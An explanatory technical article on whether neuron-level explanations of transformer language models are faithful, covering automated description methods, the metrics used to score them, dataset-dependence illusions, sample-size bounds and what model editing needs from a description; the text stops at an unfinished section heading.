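# Faithfulness of neuron-level explanations of neural networks, and their use in editing models

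## What is a neuron-level explanation, and what would make it faithful?

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through long chains of multiplication and addition. Training adjusts the numbers it multiplies by (its weights), and nobody writes down what any particular step is for. A neuron-level explanation is an attempt to describe, after training, what a single hidden unit is for. A researcher or another AI model looks at the inputs on which the unit produces a large number and gives the unit a short description, such as "days of the week" or "years".

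The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) lists safety assessments, bias detection and model editing as uses for the descriptions. Each of these uses depends on the description being right about the network. "Right" needs a precise definition, because one short phrase can imply several claims of very different strength.

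### What one neuron computes

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of a thousand numbers or more, for each token. This vector is called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back, and after the last layer a matrix turns the vector into scores for the possible next tokens. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, work on each token's vector separately and hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*). A neuron is one hidden unit of an MLP layer.

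A plain neuron has an input vector k, an output vector v and an offset b. Given the stream x, it computes one number, its activation a, and adds that multiple of v to the stream:

a = f(k · x + b)

new x = x + a v

The dot product k · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when x points in the same direction as k. The function f is a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector v is the same for every input, so the input changes only how much of v the neuron adds.

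Take a stream with only three entries, x = (2, −1, 1), and a neuron with k = (1, 0, 1), b = −1 and v = (0, 0.5, −1). The dot product is 3, the offset brings it to 2, and ReLU leaves 2 alone. The neuron adds 2v = (0, 1, −2), and the stream becomes (2, 0, −1). Had the first entry been −2, the sum would have come to −2, ReLU would have returned zero, and the neuron would have added nothing. (Real networks rescale the stream before the neuron gets it. The example skips that step.)

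The layer's output is the sum of such terms over all its neurons. The hidden layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, each layer had 4,096 neurons, and a typical input gave between 10% and 50% of them a nonzero activation, so a description of one neuron covers one term in a sum of hundreds. In at least 68% of examples, the token that scored highest in a layer's total output was not the top-scoring token for any single neuron in that layer.

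Newer models complicate the picture. SwiGLU, a gated design, has become common in language models, with adoption in the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A SwiGLU neuron has an additional input-side vector, the gate g:

a = Swish(g · x) × (k · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish(z) is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for very negative z. With the same stream (2, −1, 1), g = (1, 0, 0) and k = (0, 1, 0), the gate is Swish(2) ≈ 1.76 and the product with k is −1. The activation is therefore about −1.76, and the neuron subtracts its output vector. If the second entry of the stream were 1 instead of −1, the activation would be about +1.76 and the neuron would add the vector. A slightly negative gate input also flips the sign, since Swish(−1) ≈ −0.27.

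The description "fires on years" doesn't specify whether the activation is strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two push the output in opposite directions. Even a description with the correct sign covers only what activates the neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output vectors of neurons in 12 models. They found that most neurons in the early-middle layers add roughly the same direction they detect, while neurons in later layers tend to remove it. So two neurons could both fit the description "fires when the next word looks likely to be *review*", even though one makes *review* more likely and the other makes it less likely.

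### Units other than neurons

Researchers also explain units other than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any part of a network that yields a single number for a given input and could have a meaning of its own. One such unit is a direction, whose value is d · h, where h is the vector of all the activations in a layer and d is a fixed vector. A neuron is the special case where d has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Another such unit is a feature. Researchers find features by training a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary.

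It makes sense to look beyond individual neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on several seemingly unrelated things. A single neuron might respond to years, prices and the names of chess openings. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of such neurons in both artificial and biological networks.

A popular explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions. This works when each concept is rare. For example, suppose three concepts are assigned directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. If only one is present, at strength 1, reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so two dimensions can hold three concepts without confusion. If two are present together at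 strength 1, each reads at only half strength. Researchers dispute how well the hypothesis describes large models.

### From image networks to GPT-4

Early work on single units followed neuroscience's neuron doctrine, the idea that the individual neuron is the functional unit of a nervous system. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) made this idea measurable for image networks by comparing each hidden unit's responses with a broad set of visual concepts and giving units labels for objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colors. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), reported that the networks were more interpretable in terms of their own units than in terms of a random but equally powerful set of directions. Geva and colleagues applied the approach to language. They sampled 160 neurons and had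 graduate students look for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

Describing neurons by hand is too slow for large models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored each description by how well a language model could predict the neuron's activations from it. OpenAI, where they worked, acknowledged that GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than human ones. Within months, Huang and colleagues audited a sample and found high error rates even among the descriptions with the best scores. Descriptions had become easy to produce, but it was hard to tell which ones to believe.

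### Four claims in one description

Suppose a neuron carries the description "years". Somebody who reads that might take it to mean any of the following:

- The neuron fires on years: whenever the text contains a year, the activation is positive.
- The neuron fires only on years.
- The model uses the neuron to handle years, so that a different activation would lead to a different answer about a year.
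- Changing the neuron changes what the model does with years and leaves everything else as it was.

Observation alone is enough to check whether a neuron fires on all years and nothing else, once someone has decided which strings count as years. Huang and colleagues turn a description into a set of strings, so that "years between 2000 and 2003" becomes "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and paraphrases such as "the year before 2002". They then take the description to mean that the neuron's activation is positive if and only if the input belongs to the set. Building the set requires decisions that the description leaves open, such as whether "between" includes the endpoints. More than 30% of the GPT-4 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say which strings belong in the set for "pizza and related food items".

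One of the real neurons in their audit had the description "years, specifically four-digit years". It fired on 1959 in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, but not on 2003 in a fragment about re-entry. It also fired in a sentence that contains no year, about revamping a website.

Exclusivity is harder to achieve than it seems, because most tokens have nothing to do with any given concept. Suppose one token in a thousand is a year, and a neuron fires on every year and on 1% of all other tokens. In a million tokens, it fires on 1,000 years and 9,990 other tokens, so about nine-tenths of its firings are unrelated to years even though it detects every one.

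To find out whether the model uses the neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation. Huang and colleagues propose prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model reliably completes. While the model processes that prompt, they give the neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year for this task, the model should now output 2001. Any other output, including an unchanged 2024, means the neuron does not carry the year for this task. One failure does not disprove the description, since the model might use the neuron for a different task, but each failure makes the description less credible.

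The claim that nothing else changes is the most demanding. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, built a version of it into their idea of what it means for a model to use information: a change should alter the model's prediction with respect to one attribute and no other. If the attribute is verb tense, "makes" should become "made", and "prepared" counts as damage because the verb itself has changed. They tested this on the 768 entries of the word vectors in a multilingual version of BERT, an older language model. (They call these entries neurons, though the entries are coordinates of the vector passed between layers, not hidden MLP units.) In one experiment on Spanish gender, they shifted the 50 top-ranked entries toward their average values for another gender. The model then got 49% of its predictions wrong. In 37% of predictions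 it produced the right word in the wrong gender, which was the intended effect. The remaining 12%, about a quarter of all the errors, were wrong in some other way.

### Encoded or used, faithful or plausible

A neuron can fire on all years and only on years without contributing to how the model handles them. If we replace the output vector of the plain neuron above with (0, 0, 0), its activation stays the same on every input, so any test that compares activations with a description gives exactly the same score. But the neuron now has no effect on the rest of the model, so its activation encodes information that the model does not use.

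Antverg and Belinkov found a less artificial example, in which the information a network encodes only partly overlapped with the information it uses. The usual way to look for information in a network is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property (tense, gender, number) from the activations. They compared several methods of ranking units by importance for a property. One method picked the best small sets of units for a probe, but did poorly when they altered those units and observed the model's output. A much simpler ranking, based on the difference in average activation between the classes, usually did worse in the probing tests and better in the interventions. In most set-ups they could also zero about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 without changing the error rate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because zeroing a unit the model uses may have no effect if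 other units carry the same information.

Most published descriptions approximate which inputs make a unit active, but don't cover how the network uses that activity. Oikarinen and colleagues call such descriptions input-based. Sharkey and colleagues say that a description can cover what causes a unit to activate or what happens afterwards, and preferably both. They also want people to treat a new description as a hypothesis, and complain that their field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

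Wrong descriptions of neurons can be very convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces humans, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge an unfounded reason to trust the model.

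A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would accompany the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help establish faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

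Sharkey and colleagues point to evidence that people can find plausible explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions by looking at the inputs that activate them most. So when annotators in 2020 found a pattern for every one of 160 neurons, that did not show the neurons to be special. A comparison with random directions, like the one Zhou and colleagues made for image networks, could show whether they are.

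Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the thing it explains, so it loses information and will fail to match that thing's behavior on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and that researchers should measure degrees of it, either by model and task or by region of the input space. The "years" description, for example, might be good enough for news articles but poor for computer code.

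### Is there anything to be faithful to?

An explanation can be more or less faithful only if there is something for it to be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the model's true reasoning process, but admit that the literature has no agreed definition of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that it is something definite. They reason that a network that generalizes to cases absent from its training data must have picked up regularities in that data, and that those regularities exist as structure inside the network. The steps from input to output, stated in terms of that structure, are an explanation that the trained network already contains, whether or not anyone has extracted it. They call it the ur-explanation.

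They therefore call an explanation explanatorily faithful to a model, over a given distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it predicts at each layer closely match the model's own. Behavioral faithfulness is weaker, since it requires only that the final outputs match. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on modular addition (such as adding hours on a clock) that used a Fourier transform, a strategy its researchers understood only in retrospect. An explanation in terms of ordinary addition would have predicted the correct outputs but not the intermediate steps.

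Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be model-level, explaining the network itself and not surrounding software such as tools or sampling methods. It must be ontic, referring to real things rather than convenient idealizations. It must be causal-mechanistic, giving an unbroken chain of causes from start to finish. And it must be falsifiable. "This neuron fires on years" meets three of these conditions, since it is about the model, the neuron exists, and a test could prove the description wrong. It is not causal-mechanistic, because it only states which inputs correlate with high activations.

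They also adopt J. Harding's test for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information, so that removing it hurts performance. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. For example, copying the activation from a prompt about the year 2000 into a prompt with the word "college" in the same place should make the model more likely to treat "college" as a year. These conditions require much more than a firing pattern, but none of them requires the rest of the model's behavior to stay the same when someone changes the activation.

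The phrase "closely match" leaves the definition incomplete until someone chooses a measure of closeness and a set of inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this, and grant that the right precision and metric depend on what the interpreter wants to do. Faithfulness is well defined and testable once those choices are made, but an explanation can score differently under different choices. They also leave open whether humans can understand what a network computes. They call the conjecture that humans mostly can "explanatory optimism", and offer it without arguing that it is true. Even a perfect neuron description predicts the activation of only one unit in one layer, so by this definition it can only be a fragment of a faithful explanation.

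### What an edit needs from a description

Model editing is a targeted change to a trained model's weights, meant to alter one fact or behavior and leave the rest alone. Steering changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. For the plain neuron above, holding its activation at zero during one run is steering, and overwriting its output vector with zeros in the saved model is an edit. Both have the same effect on that run, but an operator can switch steering off for the next request, while the edit applies to every request until somebody reverses it.

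For this reason, an edit based on a description needs the strongest of the four claims. Deleting a neuron changes its layer's output on an input x by exactly −a(x) v. The network's answer on a text about pizza that mentions no years will stay the same only if the activation there is zero or the rest of the network gives the same answer without the neuron's contribution. If we know only that the neuron fires on years, we don't know its activation on the pizza text. If we know that it fires only on years, and it is a ReLU neuron, then that activation is exactly zero. Deleting it could still do damage in texts that mention years, where the same activation might contribute to a guess about the age of a person or the document. The problem is worse for gated neurons, because Swish is rarely exactly zero, so deleting one changes the layer's output at least slightly on nearly every input.

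Huang and colleagues warn that a description used to locate a stored concept must first pass an intervention test, since otherwise changing the neurons will have no effect on the model's behavior. An edit that does nothing is a milder failure than one that works but also breaks something unrelated. The editor can detect a failed edit by asking the model about the fact they tried to change, but can find the unrelated damage only by testing for it separately.

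## Does the description predict when the unit fires?

An observational test checks a description without changing the model. The tester runs a set of inputs, called the probing dataset, through the network and records the unit's activation on each. A person or a language model then reads the description, without seeing the activations, and predicts where the unit should fire. The description passes if the predictions match the record. The result depends heavily on which inputs the tester picks and how they measure the match, and some popular early choices favored descriptions that were too broad.

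### Explain, simulate, score

Most current methods derive from the procedure that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI applied to GPT-2 XL in 2023. They ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data through it and recorded how strongly every neuron fired on every token. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts in which it fired most strongly on a single token. GPT-4 then received these excerpts as a long list of tokens, each next to its activation, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) shows the format of this list.

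In the next step, simulation, a fresh copy of GPT-4 was given the description and some new excerpts, but no activations, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction was an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave to each (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If GPT-4 put 70% on 0 and 30% on 10, the prediction was 3.

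The score was the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations, over all the tokens together:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are the averages. The score r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relationship between them. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator can score well without matching the scale of the activations, as long as it predicts their pattern.

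Suppose the description is "years" and the text is "She was born in 1959", with each word as one token. The simulator predicts activations of (0, 0, 0, 0, 10). If the true activations are (0, 0, 0, 0, 8), the score is 1. If the neuron also fires at 8 on "born", the score drops to 0.61.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the team's two ways of choosing which excerpts to score. Random-only scoring used five random excerpts. Many neurons fire so rarely that five random excerpts may contain no activity to predict, so top-and-random scoring combined five of the excerpts that activated the neuron most strongly with five random ones.

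The scores were low, averaging 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions account for, about 2%. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and OpenAI said that most of those neurons were not very interesting. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell with depth in the network, and fell sharply when OpenAI tried the method on larger models.

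A low score could mean that GPT-4 was bad at writing descriptions, or that the neurons had no short description to find. In one experiment, the team started with random directions in layer 10 and alternated between writing a description of each direction and adjusting the direction to fit the description better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons in the same layer. So GPT-4 could write a high-scoring description of a suitable unit. The comparison favors the directions somewhat, because the team had optimized them for this score.

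Even a perfect score would not show how the neuron affects the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods, which might lead the model to capitalize the next word or might add one to a count of sentences. The team also devised a score based on effects, which takes more compute. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model ran and measured how much the output changed. They found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for this score and mostly used correlation instead.

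### What later description generators changed

Lee and colleagues suspected that the list of tokens and numbers was hard to read, so they tried showing the plain excerpt followed by its most strongly activating tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. When GPT-4 wrote them, it went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the noise, so the old format had not been limiting GPT-4's scores.

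Choi and colleagues at Transluce got better descriptions by generating many for each neuron and keeping the best. For each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an explainer model wrote 25 candidates, a simulator scored them on excerpts the explainer had not been given, and the highest-scoring one went into their database. Candidates for the same neuron could differ widely in quality. For one neuron, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

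Scoring that many candidates with GPT-4 would have been slow and expensive, so they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do the simulation. The whole process cost about five cents per neuron. They also wrote separate descriptions for strongly positive and strongly negative activations, since Llama's neurons are gated. For example, one neuron has strongly positive activations on mentions of the eastern United States and strongly negative ones on places in the Pacific Northwest, so a description based only on its positive activations would have omitted the Pacific Northwest.

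Their automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote by hand. Neither score is comparable with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL, because the model and the simulator were different and 20 of every 25 excerpts in the scoring set came from the top of the neuron's activation range. Choosing the highest-scoring of 25 descriptions also makes any bias in the score matter more, because the bias then affects which description people see.

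Other work changed the form of the description. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet". *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes much of the vagueness to requiring a single description per neuron, and gives a polysemantic neuron several. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two scores that do not need a prediction for every token. In detection, a judge model reads an excerpt and decides whether the description applies to it. In fuzzing, the judge sees some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description.

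### Two vectors and a metric

By 2025, researchers had published many ways to score a description but had rarely discussed which to use. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 of these methods, for image and language models, have the same three parts, and they call this framework NeuronEval.

- The activation vector a has one entry per input: the unit's activation there.
- The concept vector c also has one entry per input: how likely it is that the description applies, from 0 to 1.
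- The metric turns the two vectors into a single score.

In OpenAI's procedure, an input is a token, GPT-4's rescaled predictions are the concept vector, and the metric is correlation. In Network Dissection, an input is a pixel, the concept vector comes from human labels, and the metric is intersection over union (IoU). A common crowdsourced test also fits this framework. Raters look at the images that activate a neuron most and say whether the description matches, and the score is the share of matches.

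Many metrics need yes-or-no values. The tester then calls a unit "active" on, say, the 5% of inputs with the highest activations, and says that the description applies wherever c is at least 0.5. Write A for the number of active inputs, D for the number of inputs the description applies to, and B for the number where both hold. Then:

recall = B / A

precision = B / D

IoU = B / (A + D − B)

F1 = 2B / (A + D)

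Recall is the share of the unit's activity that the description covers, and precision is the share of the described inputs on which the unit fires. IoU and F1 combine the two, and they always rank descriptions in the same order, since F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). Some papers treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the description as a predictor of the unit, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall".

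A toy example in the paper shows why the choice matters. The probing dataset has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron fires on the first three, so it is a "pets" neuron and a = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The description "dog" gives c = (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and "animal" gives c = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). For "dog", A is 3, D is 2 and B is 2, so recall is 2/3, precision is 1 and IoU is 2/3. Oikarinen and colleagues give the first three columns below, and the F1 and correlation columns follow from the formulas.

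| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | undefined |

Someone who measured only recall would have no reason to prefer "pet" to "animal". Someone who measured only precision could not choose between "dog", "cat" and "pet". IoU, F1 and correlation all put "pet" first. (The correlation for "animal" is undefined because its concept vector never varies, so it predicts nothing about when the neuron fires.)

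### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two sanity tests for metrics. Both begin with a concept vector that fits the neuron well. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which mimics a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random inputs until there are about twice as many, which mimics a description that is too broad. A sensible metric's score should fall in both tests. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They ran the tests on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly and on real units from eight settings in vision and language.

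For example, suppose a neuron for a rare concept fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs. A correct description has 10 positive labels, the narrow version has 5 and the broad version has 20.

| Metric | Correct | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
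| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy, the share of inputs on which description and neuron agree, hardly changes when half the positive labels are removed, because on nearly all inputs the neuron is silent and the description doesn't apply. AUROC is the probability that a random active input gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. It has a similar problem with broad descriptions, since doubling the positive labels only lowers it to 0.9995.

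Five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages, and AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the prediction threshold varies. In the extra-labels test, recall did not fall for any neuron. In the missing-labels test, precision fell for only 46% of the real units, and accuracy for 24%. Metrics fail mostly because the concepts are rare. When a concept covers more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall passes the extra-labels test, but units that fire that often are not typical, and training pushes sparse autoencoder features to fire rarely.

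Random labels are a crude substitute for a bad description, but replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories gave nearly the same results. Common mistakes in descriptions also fit the pattern. For example, "years" is too narrow for a polysemantic neuron that fires on years and prices, and "birds" is too broad for a neuron that fires only on flying birds.

They also tested the metrics on neurons whose correct description they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how reliably each metric ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and IoU and F1 0.81. Precision scored 0.80 despite failing a sanity test, and recall scored 0.67. Correlation looks like the safest default. A drawback of cosine similarity is that adding a constant to all the activations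 changes it.

### Why top-activating inputs reward broad descriptions

A tester who looks only at the inputs where a unit fires most can measure only recall. If those inputs are all pictures of dogs and cats, the description "animal" fits every one. To find out that the description is too broad, the tester has to try a picture of another animal, such as a bear, and see that the unit doesn't fire.

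Adding a few random inputs to a test often fails to expose a description that is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires on one input in 1,000, and its description applies to those inputs and to just as many others. A tester scores the description on 25 strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. Each random input has a one-in-1,000 chance of being one where the description applies but the neuron is silent, so only about one test in 40 includes such an input. In the other 39, the broad description scores exactly as well as a correct one. When Oikarinen and colleagues used this mix in their tests, correlation failed, although it passes with uniformly random inputs. Its score fell in the extra-labels test for only 60% of the real units. It also did worse than plain recall on the neurons with known descriptions (0.66). They think this explains why GPT-4 descriptions with excellent scores did badly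 in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

Mixing top and random excerpts has another side effect. Half the excerpts contain strong activations and the rest contain few, so a predictor that knows which excerpts are which can get a decent correlation without any information about individual tokens. Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. Predicting each excerpt's true average activation for every token in it scored 0.288, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the description. The comparison is a little unfair, since no real simulator knows the true averages. But OpenAI's files list the five strongest excerpts first, and a rule that uses only the order of the excerpts still scored 0.227.

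Fuzzing also leaks the answer, through the number of marks on each excerpt. In stored tests of GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia, a public database of descriptions, the code that built the tests put an average of 3.6 marks on excerpts where the right answer was "no" and 1.9 on the others. A rule that classifies excerpts by counting their marks, given how many the "no" excerpts carry, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions and 0.5 for chance.

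These results don't show that the descriptions are worthless. When Chen cut the excerpts at random places to remove such clues, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so the descriptions do carry information about the units. Nor did the clues demonstrably change which features ranked above which. What they undermine is the absolute level of a score, and a score means more next to the best result that a rule can get without the description. (The level is suspect for another reason too: features from transformers with random weights score close to those from trained ones in work that Chen cites.)

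Looking only at high activations may also miss much of a neuron's influence. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* found that a neuron's impact on the network's outputs is spread fairly evenly over all inputs. Choi and colleagues sometimes traced a model's behavior to neurons whose activations were well below the levels their descriptions covered. Checking the full range with human raters is expensive because most random inputs are uninformative. *Beyond Top Activations* proposes having a model choose the most informative inputs for people to rate.

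### Another dataset, another description

Even a tester who samples the whole range of activations has to choose a body of text to sample from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, discovered by accident how much that choice can matter. They looked at which of 164,246 questions from the website Quora most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top questions included some about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles.

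The Wikipedia sentences that activated the unit most strongly opened with dates, such as 15 September 1940, and reported events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about people pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Each dataset showed a clear pattern, but no two datasets showed the same one.

They went on to annotate the top ten sentences for 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, using four datasets. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were looking at top-activating sentences or a random handful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random handfuls. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The neurons were therefore no easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. (As in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments,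 these "neurons" were not hidden MLP units, so the result may not carry over to those in full.)

Their explanation is mostly geometric. BERT places similar sentences close together, and it places the four datasets in regions so distinct that a linear classifier can tell which dataset a sentence came from. For any direction, the sentences furthest along it in one dataset tend to be close together and therefore similar. In another dataset, the furthest sentences lie in a different region. The pattern they share is real, but much of it comes from the sentences being close together, and the direction itself may represent something else or nothing.

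Some directions do track a concept throughout a dataset. In 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested within a single dataset, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 7.4% of pairs showed a trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia question set, and about 6% would do so by chance if trends in the two were unrelated.

Automated scores for sparse autoencoder features have a weakness similar to the one found with human annotators on BERT, an older model. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reran the same evaluations while changing one part of the setup at a time, using features from a small model (Pythia-160M) and a larger one (Apertus-8B). They measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For simulation scores on Pythia, this share stayed high,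 at 0.86 out of a possible 1, when they reworded the descriptions. It fell to 0.03 when they changed the corpus, and to about zero when they kept the corpus but drew different random examples.

Some dependence on the corpus is legitimate, since a feature for computer code will rarely fire on Wikipedia. But that can't explain why scores change with a new random draw, or why the ten best-scoring features on one collection of general web text overlapped with the ten best on another less than chance would predict. The average over all features varied far less (0.57 to 0.71 across four corpora on Pythia), so an average can look stable while the scores of individual features, which matter for editing a model, are mostly noise.

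### How many inputs does a test need?

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far chance in the choice of sample can mislead someone labeling a neuron. Labeling a neuron means searching for a human concept that matches part of a network on a sample of data, much as machine learning means searching for a network that matches a human concept on a sample of data. The mathematics that limits overfitting in machine learning also applies to labeling.

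Start with accuracy and a single concept. Its accuracy on n random inputs will differ from its accuracy on the whole population by more than r with probability at most 2e^(−2nr²). This is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. But someone who tries |C| concepts and keeps the winner has given luck |C| chances. To be wrong about any of them with probability at most δ, it is enough to allow each a share δ/|C|. Setting 2e^(−2nr²) equal to δ/|C| and solving for r gives

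r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 candidate concepts, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6, and r = √(10.6/20,000) ≈ 0.023. So, with 95% confidence, every measured accuracy is within 0.023 of the true accuracy, and the winning concept's true accuracy is within 0.046 (2r) of the best candidate's. Testing a million candidates instead would raise r only to 0.030.

For AUROC, which here means the chance that the neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it, the number of inputs in the formula shrinks from n to ρ(1 − ρ)n, where ρ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. If that is one in 1,000, then 10,000 inputs count as about 10:

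r = √(10.6/19.98) ≈ 0.73

AUROC runs from 0 to 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so a margin of 0.73 guarantees almost nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs.

Accuracy is easy to estimate because it mostly reflects inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron doesn't fire, but that doesn't make it the better metric. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the inputs with this concept, which are 0.1% of the total. The right description has an accuracy of 100%, and a description that never applies to anything has an accuracy of 99.9%. The gap of 0.001 is far smaller than the margin of 0.023, so the test can't distinguish between them.

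The metrics that passed the sanity tests have the same problem. The margin for IoU depends on how many inputs activate the neuron or contain the concept. If 15 of the 10,000 do, the margin is 0.59. In simulations with a concept this rare, Yan and colleagues found that AUROC converged much more slowly than IoU, but AUROC converged faster when the concept appeared in one input in 20. The practical remedy is to keep collecting inputs until enough of them are relevant.

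These are worst-case bounds, and real errors will usually be smaller. The bounds also depend on the probing dataset being a random sample from the population of interest. A million Quora questions would give a very precise estimate of how well "song titles" fits neuron 221 on Quora, but that estimate would still be wrong for Wikipedia.

### Returning a set of descriptions

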